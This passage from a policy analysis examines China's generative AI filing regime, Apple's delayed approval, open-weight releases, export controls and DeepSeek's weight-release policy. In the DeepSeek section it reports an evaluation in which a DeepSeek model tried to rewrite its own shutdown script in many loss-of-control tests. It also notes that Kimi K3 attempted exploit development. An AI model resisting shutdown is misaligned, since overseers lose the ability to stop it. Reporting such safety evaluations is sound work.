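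By the end of 2024, companies had completed about 165 more filings, almost exactly the number of models that lacked one in May. Many of those filings must have been for newer services, and nobody has matched them by name to the models waiting in May, so the backlog may not have cleared.

### How long companies wait

The CAC does not publish waiting times, but Beijing officials announced at a press conference in February 2026 that the average filing time for companies in the city had fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited "one-on-one" guidance, which had helped 54 models through the filing. Beijing's average matters more than any other city's would because 216 models there had completed the filing by then, about 27% of the national total.

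The officials were advertising their own work, so they had a reason to make the old wait look long and the new one short. It is also unclear when they start counting. If they count from when the provincial office accepts an application, the average leaves out the earlier informal consultation, which Tech Jacks Solutions puts at one to three months. An average of completed filings also excludes unfinished applications, however long they have been pending.

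Even so, the old average of four months falls within the consultancy's estimate of three to six months. City officials want the procedure to look easy and consultants want it to look hard, so their rough agreement makes both figures more credible.

If the tests stayed the same, the improvement also means that much of the earlier delay did not strengthen content control. Companies probably lost that time to incomplete documents and misunderstood requirements. Officials could remove this part of the delay without allowing any answers they would previously have blocked.

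The average also gives a rough estimate of how many services are under review at once. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, that number equals the filings completed per month times the average months each one takes, provided the process is steady. Companies completed about 67 filings a month in September and October 2026. If Beijing's two months were typical of the whole country, around 130 services would be under review at any time. At the old four months, it would be about 270. Neither estimate includes applications that never succeed, and nobody outside the government knows how many there are.

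A two-month review can delay a release by less than two months, because a company can apply while it is still finishing the app, or use the time to test the service with invited users, as Baidu did in 2023. A well-prepared company may face almost no delay. The delay is longest for a company that finishes its product before learning what provincial regulators require.

### Release dates and filing dates

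Dates for individual models would be better evidence than averages, but few can be matched reliably. Alibaba first showed its chatbot Qwen in April 2023. *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, lists a filing number for Qwen that ends in 20230901. If those digits are a date, the filing came nearly five months after the debut and one day after Alibaba's cloud unit said it was still waiting.

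However, the digits may record when an application entered the national system rather than when it was approved. Apple's filing number contains 20250616, but Apple completed its filing more than a year after 16 June 2025. If the digits do record entry, Qwen was approved somewhat later than 1 September. Either way, most of Qwen's wait fell before the Interim Measures took effect, during the same months of rule-making that kept Ernie Bot closed.

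DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had completed a filing by 31 March 2025, about ten weeks after R1 came out, according to Xinhua. That is only the latest possible date, and the company could have completed the filing long before. A filing belongs to a service, so DeepSeek may have put R1 into an app that already had one.

Such replacements seem to be common. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing information of only one of the more than 1,100 services with filings. Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in those two months. Either they don't report most new versions as changes to the filing, or the CAC doesn't announce most of the changes they report. If a new version is usually released under the old filing number, a company has to wait only when it launches the service, not each time it changes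 the model.

### Did filing hold back capability?

The best Chinese models in late 2026 are some months behind the strongest American ones, though the gap varies with the task. In July, HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, wrote that Chinese AI had outperformed the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic on certain benchmarks. A review of two to four months isn't obviously small compared with the lag, so the filing can't be dismissed as a cause just because it is short.

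The better argument against filing as the main cause of the lag is that it comes too late in a model's development. A company can train a model and publish its weights while its Chinese service is still waiting for a filing number, and researchers abroad can test the weights the same day. The published weights also trail the best American models, whereas if filing were the main cause, only the services inside China would be behind.

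A shortage of chips affects a developer much earlier than filing does. With fewer or weaker chips, a company runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models or trains them for less time, and has less capacity to serve users. Baidu's costs in the spring of 2023 were an early sign of this. HRIC reports that DeepSeek has begun to develop its own chip for inference (running a trained model) to depend less on Nvidia and Huawei as the United States tightens export controls. Because designing a chip is expensive, this suggests that chip supply is a serious concern for DeepSeek. But HRIC also notes that the project follows a broader industry trend, so DeepSeek might have wanted its own chip even without export controls.

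Filing could still slow a developer indirectly. While a service is closed to the public, the company learns from fewer users and earns less from them, and some of its engineers spend their time on keyword lists and test questions. A start-up could run out of money while waiting for approval, and comparisons of models would then omit one that might have become good. Content control could also weaken a model through its training data, though nobody has measured that effect.

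These losses were probably modest for the leading companies. By December 2024 filed services had more than 600 million registered users, according to China Daily, so established developers had plenty of users to learn from. Filing also delays mostly a company's first service, whereas a chip shortage affects every training run. Chip supply is therefore a much more likely cause of the lag than filing. Their precise shares are harder to estimate because American developers also started earlier and had more money.

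### Apple's wait

In June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, such as writing tools and photo editing. It released the first features later that year in the iPhone update iOS 18.1, but not to users in mainland China. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes what followed as two years of regulatory delays.

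Apple spent part of that time finding a Chinese partner, which it needed because China restricts foreign AI technology. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026). In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the two companies' applications had stalled at the CAC amid trade tension between China and the United States.

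| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple announces Apple Intelligence |
| Late 2024 | The first features appear in iOS 18.1, but not in mainland China |
| February 2025 | Alibaba confirms the partnership |
| June 2025 | The Financial Times reports that the applications have stalled |
| 8 July 2026 | Apple completes its filing for the iPhone |
| 15 July 2026 | The CAC announces seven on-device services, including Apple's |
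| 29 September 2026 | The industry ministry renews a phone licence that now lists the models |
| 4 November 2026 | Apple opens a test version |
| 9 November 2026 | Shanghai's internet regulator announces that the filing now covers iPads and MacBooks |
| December 2026 | Planned public release with iOS 27.3 |

Apple completed its filing a week before 15 July 2026, the date many reports give for its approval, according to the technology outlet Kuai Keji in *iPads and Macs Sold in China Can Now Use AI* (2026). The CAC made the filing public on 15 July in a notice that Xinhua's *Seven On-Device Generative AI Services for Phones Complete Filing* (2026) reproduces. The applicant was Apple's Shanghai subsidiary. All seven services in the notice run at least partly on the phone itself.

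Apple could not open the service as soon as it had the filing number, because a phone sold in China also needs a network access licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Records the ministry published on 14 October show that Apple renewed the licence for its first foldable phone, the iPhone Duo, on 29 September. They now list three filed models for the phone: Apple Intelligence, Alibaba's Qwen and Alibaba's image model Tongyi Wanxiang. On 15 October, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had been approved.

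Filing requirements also depend on the type of device. Apple's July filing covered only the iPhone, and the company had to add tablets and laptops separately, as Phoenix's *Apple Intelligence Adds Tablets and Laptops to Its Filing* (2026) reported in November. As of 2 December, the public release was still scheduled for later that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). That would be roughly five months after Apple completed the filing. The network licence explains part of that gap, and Apple's own schedule for software updates may explain another part.

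### Trade pressure, a new model or a new category?

If the applications were already at the CAC in June 2025, Apple waited at least 13 months for its filing. Companies in Beijing waited four months on average before the city improved its procedure, so an ordinary review would not explain about nine months of Apple's wait. The comparison is rough because Apple applied in Shanghai and its product was unusual.

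Trade pressure is the best-known explanation. China had a reason to make a prominent American company wait during a trade dispute, and the filing suits that purpose because officials can delay an application without issuing a refusal that the American government could protest. In its notices, the CAC also says it handles filings with "relevant departments", which it doesn't name. Mercedes-Benz had to pass review by several national authorities. A ministry concerned about trade could therefore delay an application even if no one found fault with the model's answers.

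The evidence for this explanation is still thin. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and the CAC did not explain the delay. The case would be stronger if someone could name what China received in return for the approval, or show that the application progressed after a particular agreement.

Apple may also have caused some of the delay. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the company had trained its own large language model for China with Alibaba's support (AsiaOne, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, 2026). Its strategy there had been to rely on other companies' models. If Apple changed models while its application was pending, officials would have had to test a different system. How much delay this added depends on when Apple made the change. But Apple might have changed models because the original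 application had stalled.

The Mercedes-Benz filing, which went through in November 2025 while Apple was still waiting, suggests that officials weren't simply keeping foreign companies out. But Mercedes-Benz is German and its assistant runs on a Chinese model, whereas Apple is American and, according to ChinaTechNews, could become the first foreign company allowed to operate its own model in China. Either difference could explain why Apple had to wait and Mercedes-Benz got through. Only the difference in nationality would have much to do with the trade dispute, since a regulator might want to examine a foreign company's own model more closely with or without one.

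The notice of 15 July also weakens the trade explanation, because domestic phone makers received their approvals in the same list as Apple. Officials may not have decided until 2026 how to handle models that run on a phone, in which case Apple and its Chinese competitors spent part of their wait held up by the same unsettled policy. Content is harder to control on such models. A company can block a new forbidden topic within minutes on a chatbot that runs on its servers, but it can't do this as easily for a model on millions of phones, some of them offline. The CAC's announcements fit this explanation. The one for May and June 2026 mentions no on-device services, while Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026) counts seven for July and August, and three more followed by the end of October.

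However, appearing on the same list does not prove that the Chinese phone makers waited as long as Apple. They were already selling phones with AI features while Apple had none to offer in the country, so a late filing for an on-device service hurt them far less. They may also have applied much later than Apple. Their application dates would largely settle the question. If they applied in mid-2025, the new category is the better explanation, but if they applied in the spring of 2026 and passed within a few months, officials were probably holding Apple back.

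On the present evidence, trade tension probably accounts for some of the nine months, but not necessarily for most of them. A long wait at the CAC can't simply be attributed to content control, still less to safety, because officials can use the same procedure to put pressure on a foreign government, and nobody outside can see which purpose an individual delay serves.

Chinese companies benefited, whether or not officials intended it. Apple chose Alibaba as a partner and also plans to use technology from Baidu. ByteDance supplies the model behind the Mercedes-Benz assistant. For two years, Apple could not advertise AI features to Chinese phone makers' customers. The filing requirement works much like a trade barrier for foreign companies, protecting the same Chinese developers that it requires to test their models.

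Apple is also releasing less in China than elsewhere. The first batch of features includes live translation, writing tools and the removal of unwanted objects from photographs. It leaves out Image Playground, which makes pictures from a description, and the newer version of Genmoji, which makes custom emoji. Text generation is limited. Content control is a natural explanation for these gaps, since a model that creates pictures or text can produce forbidden content far more easily than one that translates a user's own words. The new AI version of Siri is also missing, but Apple introduced it only in June 2026, a month before the filing went through, so it may have come too late for the first release.

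## Does the regime restrain the release of open-weight models?

The filing regime has done little to hold back the release of open-weight models. Chinese developers have published some of their strongest models for anyone to download, apparently without waiting for the CAC. Since October 2026 a separate trade rule has required companies to register certain releases, but the government has promised to permit open-source ones automatically. The most detailed conditions on publishing weights came from a developer, DeepSeek, in a document that it posted on its website on 3 December 2026 and that was no longer there the next day.

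### Why the filing misses published weights

The Interim Measures are written for services that somebody runs, so the duties fall on whoever hosts a public chatbot and, on an ordinary reading, not on a developer that only uploads a model. A company can stop illegal output and correct a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it can't see what the model generates or take the files back.

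The filing rules might still cover open weights. The 2022 rules on synthetic media require the "technical supporters" of a service to file their algorithms, and a developer whose weights power another company's chatbot might count as one, even if the two companies have never been in contact. The CAC also has enough discretion to treat a download as a service to the public. But several Chinese legal scholars have called for a new system of tiered controls on open weights, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Their call for a new system suggests that the existing filing requirement does not cover weights.

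The filing can still affect how a published model behaves, though this does not delay its release. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, both run filed services in China, and officials may test a service without its moderation layer. Developers therefore have a reason to train political refusals into the model, and those refusals remain in the weights they publish. Webster notes that Chinese models come with "some degree of political discipline" built in. Foreign users who download a model may encounter Chinese content controls, though skilled users can retrain it to remove them. A developer could also train a separate version for foreign users, but it would have to pay to maintain both.

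### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. DeepSeek appeared among the companies with a completed filing by the end of March, but there is no sign that it had to wait for the filing before releasing R1's weights. Officials could not have stopped the model after seeing how popular it was, because people around the world already had copies.

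R1 also changed what other companies did. The start-up Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang quote its director of product strategy, Li Zixuan, as saying that R1 had shown the company's leaders how famous an open model could make them. He added that Zhipu had to be open to reach American customers, because "people just don't accept your API". The Interim Measures were in force both before and after Zhipu's change of approach, so they don't explain it.

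Kimi K3 is a better test because officials were openly considering limits by the time it appeared. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day of its announcement it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched front-end coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish the weights of such a capable model.

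The 11 days between K3's announcement and publication would have left time for a review. But Moonshot had set the date in advance and uploaded the files a day early, which would have been difficult if it were waiting for an official decision. Outsiders still cannot rule out that officials cleared K3 privately before the announcement. On 7 July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Moonshot published K3's weights 20 days later, so the reported talks did not stop one of the most capable open releases of the year.

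### Why Beijing has let the releases continue

The government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster concludes that officials did not regard them as an unacceptable risk. This assumes that officials had examined the danger and could agree on what to do about it, but the releases would also have gone ahead if ministries had disagreed. The July consultations make it likely that some officials had noticed the issue, but they don't show that officials had reached a common judgment.

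The benefits of open release are easier to establish. Webster writes that open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, attracted investment and talent to start-ups, and undercut American companies' expensive services. They also suit a country short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. They add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products directly to a model whose weights are public.

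Cheung and Wang also see a security benefit. A Chinese ministry, bank or military unit that has the weights can run the model offline on classified data, and no provider can cut off its access. By this reasoning, publishing weights makes the state less dependent on foreign companies and on large Chinese ones, so it does not simply trade security for growth. But a government could get the same benefit by giving the weights only to domestic users, so the argument explains why Beijing wants such models better than it explains why foreigners are allowed to download them.

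Webster doubts that officials would change their minds because of dissidents using an uncensored model to organise against the Communist Party, which is what many foreigners expect. People in China, he argues, still have to reach an audience through platforms that check their identity and monitor their posts. The best models also need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to do serious harm, and that the United States, which has it, already has stronger models.

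The hardware argument is weaker for criminals, who can rent servers or use a hosting company that does little to check its customers. Webster thinks that cyberattacks could well lead to controls. A joint American and British government analysis rated the attack capabilities of leading Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Webster replies that a dangerous attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model, and that China was already vulnerable to foreign intelligence services before open models appeared.

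He also considers biological and chemical weapons. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might frighten China's leaders, but they could respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train the model to refuse. It is doubtful that refusal training would be enough for open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away, though removing the material before training is harder to undo.

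Webster argues that if the best open Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about six months, Americans will probably meet any new danger first, and Beijing can watch what happens before deciding whether to block the next release. This works only if the danger becomes visible within those six months. It may not, because an American company may restrict its model to trusted customers and monitor how they use it, so that little goes wrong. The same capability could do far more harm in an open-weight model, and Beijing could not withdraw the weights after their release.

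### Xi's speech and the forecasts of a clampdown

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". This was part of the first of his four points, and some listeners took it as a commitment to open weights. In the second point, Xi called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster compares the first two points with the Interim Measures, which give equal emphasis to development and security, and concludes that the leadership wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

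Even the first half of the speech was a weaker commitment than it seemed. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the Chinese term covers much more than model weights. The state news agency Xinhua used it in March for chip architecture. Beijing could therefore stop the publication of weights and still claim to support open source. "Controllability" is just as vague, since it can mean state control or keeping an AI system from escaping human control.

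Several analysts expected Beijing to use this freedom. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thought China might find the next open models too dangerous to release. He compared them to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected American organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Uren (2026), in a newsletter carried by Lawfare, wrote that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

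Reports of official talks supported these forecasts. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting AI and semiconductor companies on how to keep strategic technology in China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed that nothing had been decided, but advised businesses to stop assuming that every new Chinese model would be released abroad immediately with downloadable weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) that state support for open models might not last.

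Chinese scholars had meanwhile proposed ways to decide which models developers could release openly. At a roundtable in May 2026, convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, submit frontier technology to export controls and a security assessment, and in principle not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models whose weights nobody could publish, for example because they could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The two proposals would not always ban the release of the same models, because Chen's top tier depends on how important the technology is to the state, while Huang's list depends on how much harm someone could do with it.

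### The export-control proposal of October 2026

On 16 October the government responded with a milder proposal than Chen's. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 14 technologies to the first list and 26 to the second. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

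The AI entries cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the most detailed public explanation, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The first concern is training data. Companies could not export large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. They would face restrictions on models of any size trained on "important data", the class below it.

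The second concern is sensitive use. The proposal would restrict agents above a set level of performance and ban the export of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. According to the ministry's spokesperson, as reported by Phoenix, the banned list also includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted list includes AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. The third concern is computing power, including chip design and the fast connections inside large clusters.

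The catalogue also contains thresholds for large models, which according to Stan are more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the second. Its weights are already public, so the controls would not apply to it, but they could apply to a successor of the same size.

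The controls would impose different requirements depending on how the technology leaves the country. Phoenix, Yicai and AsiaOne report that the ministry distinguishes the following cases in its explanations.

| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| It is already public through an open-source release or academic paper | Outside the controls |
| Foreigners use a restricted model through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
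| A light version of a restricted model runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| A company publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic permit |
| A company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic permit available |
| A company installs a restricted model abroad in other ways | Within the controls |
| The technology is on the banned list | No export |

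The spokesperson said that automatic permits would let companies export almost as soon as they applied, but did not explain what would happen if a company wanted to publish something on the banned list, such as a model trained on core data. A permit would make little sense for such a model, so the proposal could amount to a ban on releasing its weights.

A temporary duty to register applied from the day of the announcement. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the proposed list. If it is, they must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, according to Yicai. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. Publishing weights gives foreigners a licence to use them, so a company could reasonably conclude that it must register an open release.

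Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. If the account is right, registration took at most six days, compared with an average of two months for a generative AI filing in Beijing. The two cases may not be typical, because an official who wanted to show that the new rules were harmless would have chosen well-known companies and processed them quickly.

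Public comments closed on 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Open releases continued after comments closed. On 4 December, TechNode published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and a report that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B. Judging by its name, Alibaba's model has 35 billion parameters, less than 2% of the reported threshold, so its release is poor evidence of how officials would treat another model like Kimi K3.

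So far Webster's expectation has held up better than the forecasts of a clampdown. The government built a system of control and then exempted most of what foreign users of open models care about. But the ministry now expects companies to come to it before certain releases, which the filing never required. If officials later wanted to examine frontier models individually, they could stop granting the permits automatically, without creating a new procedure.

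### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

Some developers have begun to set their own limits. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek Spells Out for the First Time When It Will Not Open Its Weights* (2026). DeepSeek went further, with a 12-page policy that describes when it would not publish weights. *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules* (Cheng, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy.

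The policy treats an online service and a download as separate releases. DeepSeek can moderate a model's answers on its own servers, but those safeguards don't come with the weights. Before publishing any model's weights, it therefore has to test the model without those safeguards. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk enough.

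Downloaded weights come without the provider's safeguards, and an evaluation published a week earlier showed how much those safeguards can matter. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI, the safety organisation that also works with TC260, to examine DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test of loss of control, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the safeguards and 12% with them.

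DeepSeek then compares the model with others and puts it in one of three tiers, separately for each of the four areas.

| Tier | Compared with other models in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open-weight model, but behind the frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, tests without the service's moderation, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
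| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | Analysis showing a sufficient, documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Models are compared because weights add little danger if people can already download something stronger. But the comparison also makes the standard depend on the least cautious developer. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack ability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and can be released after a routine assessment, although it is as dangerous as before. If every developer used the same rule, one careless release would make it easier for all the others to release their models.

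The policy partly addresses this problem by requiring DeepSeek to record how much risk a model adds and how it contributes to the accumulated risk. The red lines, which DeepSeek takes from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are also meant to be absolute. The framework involves analysing where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. But the policy requires this analysis only from L2 upwards, so DeepSeek doesn't have to do it for a model that a rival's release has moved into L1.

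Because the best Chinese models still trail the American frontier, L2 is likely to matter more than L3 for now. DeepSeek often competes to publish the strongest open model, and whenever it succeeds in one of the four areas, the committee has to approve the weights. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join only when invited. The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but DeepSeek employees still make the final decision.

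Outsiders can't easily check the result either. DeepSeek promised to summarise its evaluations and explain its decision to publish in the document that accompanies each model. It did not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins, and it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers. It is also unclear whether the policy still applies. Guancha noticed on 4 December that DeepSeek had removed the policy from its website, and reported no explanation. The company may have been correcting the document, or reconsidering it after developers voiced concern that DeepSeek was giving up on open models.

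### Whose restraint is it?

State pressure probably explains some of DeepSeek's policy. The April 2026 ethics measures directed companies to set up ethics committees, and DeepSeek calls its own an AI science and technology ethics committee. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework had also called for closer assessment of open weights. Alibaba and Tencent may have another reason for caution, because a model that is very good at writing malicious code might count as banned technology under the export proposal. Making the model worse at cyberattacks before release would reduce that risk.

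But none of these rules required three tiers, a comparison with the best open model or tests without safeguards. The policy also appeared shortly after similar steps abroad. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek Publishes an AI Risk Management Policy*, compares it with OpenAI's statement of 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic's announcement of 30 November that it had delayed its next model. Anthropic's announcement can't have prompted DeepSeek's work, because it came only three days before the policy was published, too little time to write twelve pages and set up a new committee. It may have affected when DeepSeek published, though. The influence of Concordia AI's evaluation and red lines on the policy's content is easier to trace.

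Business strategy can also keep weights closed. ByteDance has never opened its main Doubao models, and Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks Alibaba did this mainly to draw customers to its large cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models and sought a share of the revenue from companies that host them. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would not normally hold back one version and then allow a newer one. Cheung and Wang mention Chinese reports that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers cared more about API revenue.

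The government's export proposal is mainly about keeping technology at home. It would apply when a foreigner buys control of the technology, and it is in the same catalogue as solar panels and gene therapies. During the summer's talks, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Yet the ministry gave open weights an automatic permit. A state that wanted above all to prevent misuse would have restricted open weights first, because a criminal can download them as easily as a researcher.

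Parts of the proposal do address misuse, particularly the ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code. The spokesperson warned that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and said that AI must always remain under human control. These concerns overlap with frontier safety, but the proposed controls apply to exports, so a Chinese company could still develop the same system and supply it to customers at home without an export permit.

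Control of speech explains the filing requirement but very little else about how the government treats AI models. The CAC has much less reason to care what a model tells a user in Brazil than what a chatbot tells a user in Beijing, and the filing already covers the chatbot. The government can therefore be strict about chatbots and relaxed about open weights without contradicting itself. If officials ever block an open release, they are more likely to be those worried about cyberattacks or the loss of valuable technology than those who check whether chatbots refuse the questions they are supposed to.

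## What does the regime show about a state's willingness to trade speed for control?

The Chinese government has given up some speed in exchange for control over what chatbots tell the public, but only speed it could easily spare. It made new services wait a few months and left the training of models almost untouched. The filing regime is therefore good evidence that a state can slow all its domestic companies at once, but much weaker evidence that a state would slow down in a race against a foreign rival.

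People who want governments to slow dangerous AI development can still build an argument on the regime. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Chinese state imposed a wait that the market would not have imposed.
2. The wait had a cost.
3. The state accepted the cost for a public purpose.
4. So states can restrain an AI race when they care enough about something else.

### Did the state impose the wait?

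The approval requirement delayed chatbots in China. It probably accounts for two to four months of Ernie Bot's 168-day wait, though American companies also kept users on waiting lists in 2023. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that testing at first slowed deployment across the industry, and that some companies waited several months for regulators to decide. Others moved from generative AI to industrial applications after seeing the requirements. Those companies don't appear in any list of filings, so the length of the wait understates how much the rules held back generative AI.

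Officials preferred an open-ended wait to a chatbot that nobody had examined. They could have let companies open their chatbots and file afterwards, as the 2022 rules allowed for recommendation algorithms. But they may not have had a particular number of months in mind. The CAC was still writing its rules for most of the 168 days, so the length of the wait is poor evidence of how long a delay they would have chosen.

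Any speed the state gave up for control was in opening services, not in developing or releasing models. A company waiting for its filing number could keep training its models and could publish their weights.

### How much did the wait cost?

In June 2023, between the strict draft and the softer final rules, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) argued that regulation was a serious burden on Chinese developers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just voiced a fear common in Washington when he warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The paper responded that Chinese developers were well behind and already worked under much tighter rules.

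Their argument about censorship was based on the crudeness of the available methods. Developers could not precisely remove one forbidden opinion from a language model, so they had to make the whole chatbot more evasive and less useful. Developers everywhere faced this choice, but a mistake could have far worse consequences for a Chinese company. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

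Part of this case has not held up. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China trailed by "years, not months", and Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. By late 2026 it was some months. They were more careful about the rules, which they thought "could prove a real impediment". The rules did impede the opening of services, but there is little sign that they held back capability. One reason is that, a month after they wrote, the government dropped the demand for true and accurate training data, which was one of the provisions that worried them most. Their concern about chips has held up better. Of the Chinese models they studied, 17 ran on Nvidia's chips and only three on Chinese ones.

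In 2023, Sheehan advised American lawmakers that the United States could risk regulating AI because China was far behind. He gave the same advice in 2026 because China had largely caught up despite imposing the world's most burdensome AI rules. He attributes China's progress mainly to capital, talent and computing power rather than the rules, though he thinks it helped that China wrote narrow rules, revised them often and gave regulators years of practice with the technology.

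China might have caught up sooner without the wait, so catching up does not prove that the wait did no harm. But the harm officials expected is a better measure of their willingness to trade speed for control than the harm that followed. In 2023, they had reason to expect a lot, because China was behind and its chip supply was under threat. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, cite the legal scholar Wang Liming, who considered falling behind the greatest danger.

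The government responded by choosing which delays to accept. It softened the draft's rules on training data, which would have set companies back by months, as the New York Times reported. It kept the examination of chatbots, which delayed Baidu by a few months. The two delays are similar in length, but retraining models without the wider internet would have left Chinese developers further behind American ones. Opening a chatbot late did them much less harm, because ChatGPT could not take their customers in the meantime.

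*Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy, argues that China does not put leadership in AI above everything else. The filing regime supports this claim, but it shows only that China accepted a kind of delay that did little to threaten that leadership.

### Video games and tutoring

Beijing has given up much more for control in other industries. Every video game sold in China needs official approval, and regulators stopped granting it from late March to December 2018 and again from late July 2021 to April 2022. According to China's game-industry association, sales growth fell from 23% in 2017 to about 5% in 2018. After the later freeze, annual sales fell about 10%, from 296.5 billion yuan in 2021 to 265.9 billion in 2022.

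The freezes explain only part of these losses. Consumers were spending less in 2022, and the government had limited children to about three hours of online games a week. The 2018 freeze began when the party's propaganda department took over game approvals, so it was partly a result of reorganisation, much as Baidu's wait was partly a result of rule-making. But when officials imposed another freeze in 2021, they knew from experience what it would do to the industry.

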